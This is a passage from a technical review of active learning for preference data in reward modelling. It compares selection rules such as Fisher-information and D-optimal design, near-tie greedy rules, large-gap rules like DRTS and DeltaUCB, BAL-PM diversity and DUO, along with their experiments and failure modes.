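Here d dᵀ is the outer product, a matrix containing the product of every two entries of d. Summing this matrix over all labelled pairs and inverting the result gives the approximate covariance of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

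With one feature and a true weight of 1, the information is P(1 − P)d². The last column of the table assumes that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did.

| Feature difference | P | Entropy (bits) | Information | Information with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

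Uncertainty sampling ranks the first pair highest, although its label gives no information about the weight. The two outputs have identical features, so votes would split evenly whatever the weight was. A comparison is most informative when the difference is about 2.4, where 92% of labellers agree. It would take about 220 comparisons with a difference of 1 to estimate the weight as precisely as 100 of these. At larger differences, the answer is too predictable to be very informative. Random answers cut the information at a difference of 4 by about three quarters and move the peak down to about 2.

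With more than one feature, a near tie can be very informative. Suppose the features are correctness and brevity, each with a weight of 1. Two paraphrases might differ by 0.1 in correctness and −0.1 in brevity, while a correct but long answer and a short but flawed one might differ by 2 and −2. Both pairs have a reward gap of zero and the maximum entropy, so an uncertainty score based only on P is the same for both. But the second pair contains 400 times as much information, because its votes show how people weigh correctness against brevity.

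### The case for moderate gaps

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, built a selection rule on this formula. They argue that a good comparison should pair outputs with very different features but only a moderate difference in reward. They liken a large difference in reward to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

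With several features, the information matrix must be summarised as a single number. Shen and colleagues use its determinant, an approach called D-optimal design. If the features don't interact, the determinant is the product of the information about each weight. A batch that gives 10 units of information about one weight and 0.1 about another scores 1, while a batch that gives 5 units about each scores 25. The rule therefore favours batches that cover all the features.

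A second version also includes the information in the pairs already labelled. Adding one pair then increases the logarithm of the determinant by log(1 + P(1 − P)σ²), where σ² is the variance of the pair's reward gap given the labels so far. A near tie whose reward gap is already well estimated has a small σ² and so a low score.

In practice, Shen and colleagues use the last layer of a neural reward model as the features and the current model's predictions for P. To show how the rules differ, they trained a small network on a two-peaked reward in a plane, selecting 200 comparisons per round. The D-optimal rule often paired many points with a single anchor point. The entropy rule paired points of similar reward, and a rule that picks the largest predicted gap paired extreme points with many others.

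Their main experiments used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, formed up to 20,000 candidate pairs and selected 125 to 1,000 of them. An existing reward model supplied the labels. They compared eight selection rules, including random selection, entropy, the largest gap and BatchBALD. For each rule, they measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. Over five runs, the two D-optimal rules learned faster and more steadily than the others. These two rules also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining.

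Every rule improved when the program could compare responses to different prompts, and entropy improved most. The Fisher formula suggests this is because entropy ignores the size of the feature difference, which is probably larger when two responses with similar rewards answer different questions. A reward model that scores each response separately can compare such responses as easily as responses to the same prompt, but a person would find it harder to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

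#### A lone pair can still rank first

The D-optimal rule doesn't remove the outlier problem. Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking an enormous number of combinations, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They start with all the candidates, calculate how quickly the determinant would fall if each one counted slightly less, and keep those with the largest effect. This ranks each pair by

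P(1 − P) dᵀM⁻¹d

where M is the total information in all the candidates. The score lies between 0 and 1, and statisticians call it leverage. If 99 identical pairs differ only in one feature and a single pair differs only in another, the 99 pairs score about 0.01 each and the single pair scores 1. A garbled pair would therefore rank first if its outputs differed in a feature that no other pair varied in, however small the difference.

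This effect is limited because the scores add up to at most the number of features. With 64 features, no more than 64 pairs can score close to 1, about an eighth of a batch of 500. The experiments weren't designed to measure the harm from such pairs, since a reward model gives a consistent label even to text that no person could judge.

### The case for near ties

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that pairs with small reward differences are worth labelling because they are the most ambiguous. Its goal is to predict the winner of every pair in the pool correctly. This requires only the sign of each difference, not its size, so labels should go to pairs whose sign is still in doubt.

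The paper's simpler rule, which it calls greedy, gives each pair a confidence interval for its reward gap. If D is the margin of error and ĝ the estimated gap, the score is:

Remaining uncertainty = D − |ĝ|

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. The table gives four invented pairs. Its last column shows the P(1 − P)σ² term from the D-optimal rule, where σ is half the margin of error.

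| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Interval | Remaining uncertainty | P(1 − P)σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

Plain uncertainty sampling would select pair 4, which has the smallest gap but is already well understood. A rule based only on the margin of error would select pair 1, although its winner is clear. The greedy rule and the D-optimal score both select pair 3. They differ only in the next choice, which is pair 2 for the greedy rule and pair 1 for the D-optimal score.

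The paper proves that using the size of the gap can save many labels. In its example, each of n pairs depends on its own feature. All but one have a gap of 1, and the last has a small gap ε. A rule based only on the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of n/ε² labels, whereas the greedy rule needs about n + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

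The example also shows a drawback of this goal. About half of the 200 labels go to a single pair on which labellers split 52.5% to 47.5%. If the gap were 0.01, that pair alone would need on the order of 10,000 labels, and an exact tie, which the theory assumes does not occur, would never be settled. A team training a reward model would gain almost nothing from knowing which side of a nearly tied pair has the majority.

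A second, more elaborate algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to predict every pair correctly. It repeatedly removes pairs whose sign is clear and concentrates on the rest. The guarantee requires a final step in which people label all the selected pairs again, because the confidence bound holds only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on their labels. In the experiments, a practical version skipped this step and used all the labels it had collected.

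#### Tests of the near-tie rules

The researchers tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using fixed features from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They labelled 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Models trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted preferences on new pairs more accurately than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. Plain uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. D-optimal design started well and then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to D-optimal design ignoring the labels, although their formula for it includes the current model's predictions.

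They also had each trained reward model choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models evaluated the choices, and the results generally favoured the greedy rule, though some confidence intervals included zero.

A synthetic test of the elaborate algorithm shows a weakness of plain uncertainty sampling. The pool had 60 easy pairs, with gaps of 0.61 to 1.00, and 40 hard pairs, with gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09. The hard pairs had small feature differences that pointed in similar directions. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these pairs, which gave little information about the other features. Even after 20,000 labels, it produced confident predictions for far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection.

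The size of the failure follows from the Fisher formula. A hard pair has a feature difference of length 0.15, so one label gives at most 0.25 × 0.15², or 0.0056 units of information. An easy pair with a gap of 0.8 gives 0.21, about 38 times as much. The researchers built this structure into the pool, so the test doesn't show how often it occurs. But near-identical responses to the same prompt would produce a similar structure, and each would look ordinary on its own, like the collective outliers in visual question answering.

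### The case for large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* does the opposite and selects pairs for which the model predicts a large difference in quality. Its two rules apply the "delta learning hypothesis", which is that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

The pipeline processes about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, 30 language models write a response, and an ensemble of small networks predicts every response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picks two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judges which is better. None of the rules can skip a prompt that isn't worth labelling, because they only choose between responses to a given prompt.

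The first new rule, DRTS, reverses part of Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. The second, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, measured from the top of the better response's plausible range to the bottom of the worse response's. The researchers compared these rules with InfoMax, which picks the pair whose predicted probability has the widest plausible range, and with two methods designed to find the best response.

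For example, suppose four responses have predicted rewards of 3.0 ± 0.2, 2.8 ± 0.3, 1.0 ± 1.5 and −1.0 ± 0.4. DeltaUCB would compare the first and last, whose gap could be as large as 4.6. InfoMax would compare the second and third, because the probability that the second wins could be anywhere from 50% to 97%. Plain uncertainty sampling would choose the first two, which have the smallest gap.

The table shows how much each rule improved the average score on four benchmarks after DPO and the accuracy of a separate reward model on RewardBench 2. It also gives the judge's average ratings, from 1 to 5, of the preferred and rejected responses.

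| Rule | Gain after DPO | Reward model gain | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

After DPO, the large-gap rules produced more than twice the gain of random selection. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they beat random selection with 60,000 labels. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about half of their gain, but without it DRTS (0.083) and DeltaUCB (0.067) would still be ahead of random selection (0.036).

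Of these rules, InfoMax is the closest to uncertainty sampling based on disagreement. It did worse than random selection after DPO and about the same for reward modelling, where the paper treats differences under 0.02 as insignificant. It mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and so hard to predict. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB failed because they found excellent responses but compared them with each other, so the two were often nearly tied.

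The advantage for reward modelling is doubtful. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the gain from random selection in the main comparison. The repeated runs may have used different settings, since the best settings for reward modelling and for DPO were not always the same. The gains after DPO were much closer to those in the main comparison, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

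Part of the contrast is also specific to DPO. With two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, random selection did remarkably well on large datasets, but the large-gap rules still reached their best results with far fewer labels.

### Different goals, and one real conflict

The arguments for moderate gaps and near ties overlap. Both rules favor pairs whose reward gap is uncertain and not already known to be large, which is why both chose pair 3 in the four-pair example. For a feature difference of a given length, the Fisher information is highest when the gap is zero. It peaks at a gap of 2.4 when larger gaps come from larger feature differences in the same direction.

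Their goals explain much of the remaining difference. A team that only needs to know which item wins each pair can stop labelling a pair once the winner is clear, while a team estimating the weights should continue as long as the labels improve the estimate. A reward model used in training must also give realistic gap sizes, because the language model learns from the scores as well as their order.

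In DPO fine-tuning, by contrast, the model gives every pair a probability of 0.5 before training, so the first labels all get equal weight in the update. A large predicted gap makes the label more reliable and ensures that the preferred response is clearly worth imitating. The label also isn't redundant for this model, because the prediction came from the separate ensemble.

But if the winner is so predictable, asking for a label may be unnecessary. *ActiveUltraFeedback* includes a baseline that always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and counts the larger model's response as the winner. This baseline uses no labels and had the highest gain after DPO, 0.137. For reward modelling, its gain was only 0.100, far below random selection. The large-gap rules also benefited from earlier labels, because their ensemble was built on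 a reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, already trained on millions of preference pairs.

Findings on reward models conflict. Shen and colleagues found that the D-optimal rules beat selection by the largest gap, while the main results of *ActiveUltraFeedback* favour large gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* didn't test a D-optimal rule, and its pool mixed responses from strong and very weak models. In such a pool, a large predicted gap usually reflects a real difference in quality. When the researchers limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the performance of DRTS after DPO fell substantially. When responses are similar in quality, the largest predicted gap is more likely to be an error, and Muldrew and colleagues used a similar rule specifically to find confident mistakes.

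None of the three projects paid people for new labels. Human labellers would probably weaken the case for selecting near ties more than the case for other selection rules, because disagreement and carelessness matter most where the true gap is small. The comparisons in the Anthropic dataset do come from people, but each pair has one fixed label, so the experiment on it couldn't collect the repeated votes the theory relies on.

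### Spreading labels over different prompts

A rule can also fail because it keeps asking similar questions. Melo and colleagues found that selecting by BALD did no better than random selection on the Reddit summaries, and they blamed repeated prompts. Their own rule, BAL-PM, chooses the pair that maximises

BALD(pair) + β × H(labelled prompts with this one added)

where H is the entropy of the prompts' distribution in the language model's feature space, and the constant β sets how much diversity counts. This entropy is high when the labelled prompts are spread widely and low when they are bunched together. It doesn't use any preference labels.

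The program estimates each prompt's contribution to H from its neighbours:

e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / m

Here D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its kth nearest neighbour among all prompts, n(x) is the number of labelled prompts within that distance, m is the number of features, and ψ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt scores highly if it is far from other prompts and few of its neighbours have labels. To fill a batch, the program selects one pair at a time and updates n(x) after each choice. The BALD scores stay fixed until people have labelled the whole batch, so the program doesn't have to retrain the ensemble after every choice.

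BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences between Reddit summaries equally well. On news summaries, it needed 68% fewer, although every training label came from Reddit. BALD alone also beat random selection on the news summaries, so diversity doesn't explain all of that gain. The reduction on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter base model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM also beat three methods that add randomness to BALD.

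These are the clearest savings on human preference labels among the uncertainty-based methods, and they come from the same Reddit comparisons on which Gleave and Irving found no benefit. This suggests that redundancy was one reason for the earlier failure. But the calculation leaves out the 33,083 labelled pairs that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training each model, which a team with a small budget wouldn't have. Random selection also repeatedly picked prompts that already had labels. A comparison with random selection of one pair per prompt would show how much of the saving remains.

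### When diversity attracts nonsense

Density weighting favours pairs that resemble the rest of the pool, whereas BAL-PM favours isolated prompts, because D(x) is largest for them. Doubling a prompt's distance from its neighbours adds 0.69β to its score, equivalent to raising its BALD score by that amount. In the printed formula, labelled neighbours reduce the score much less, because their effect is divided by the number of features, usually thousands in a language model of this size. Even so, almost every batch in the experiments contained no repeated prompts.

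Melo and colleagues acknowledge the danger and compare it to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning. An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because every frame is new. BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts if the language model spreads them across its feature space. If the model places them in one small region, labelling a few would make BAL-PM less likely to select the rest. The researchers expect better language models to reduce the problem.

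Their main experiments don't test this. They count how many distinct prompts each method selects, and a nonsensical prompt counts as distinct. The pool also consists of real Reddit posts, so it may have contained few nonsensical prompts. The 33% saving on this pool may not hold for prompts collected automatically from the web.

The entropy term also depends only on the prompts, so it would neither favour nor penalise a garbled summary of an ordinary post. BALD might still rank the pair highly. A filter for malformed outputs would therefore address a different problem from the one BAL-PM solves.

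### Diverse, uncertain and on-policy questions

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines diversity with a test of relevance. It trains simulated robots from comparisons between clips of behaviour. A robot's policy is its strategy for choosing actions, and behaviour is "on-policy" if the current policy would be likely to produce it. The researchers argue that learning to judge behaviour the robot no longer shows does little to improve its next actions.

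The method selects questions in three stages.

1. It calculates how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each stored recording. It samples recordings in proportion to how far their log-probability is above average, and never samples those below average.
2. It cuts the sampled recordings into clips and pairs them at random. It drops any pair on which all the ensemble members predict the same winner, and ranks the others by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probability.
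3. It groups the top-ranked pairs by how their predicted reward differences change over time, and asks about the pair nearest the centre of each group.

For example, suppose four recordings have log-probabilities of −40, −50, −60 and −90, with an average of −60. The first is 20 above average and the second is 10 above, so the program samples them with probabilities of two thirds and one third, and never samples the other two. It can still sample older recordings if they resemble what the robot does now.

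Feng and colleagues report that, on a range of movement and manipulation tasks, the method matched or beat earlier ones with the same number of questions or fewer. Each of the three stages helped on its own, and they worked better together. The method also performed well when teachers sometimes answered irrationally. This is a useful test of label noise, but it doesn't show whether the selected clips are themselves abnormal.

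Before the uncertainty ranking begins, the first stage removes one kind of outlier, behaviour that the current policy would almost never produce. One could apply the same test to a language model's outputs, and most garbled text would probably fail it. The test would have to average the log-probability over the tokens, because a sum would penalize long answers. Like other typicality filters, it would also remove unusual but valuable answers.

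The second stage doesn't protect against garbled pairs. Of the four pairs used earlier to compare variance and BALD, it would drop C, because all three members predict the same winner, but it would rank D, the garbled pair, above B.

Grouping reduces the number of outliers selected if the outliers resemble one another. In the toy pool, 74 of the 100 most uncertain pairs were outliers. If the program sorted those 100 pairs into 20 groups and the outliers filled only five of them, they would take five of the 20 questions instead of about 15. If the outliers all differed from one another, they could fill most of the groups, and grouping would help very little.
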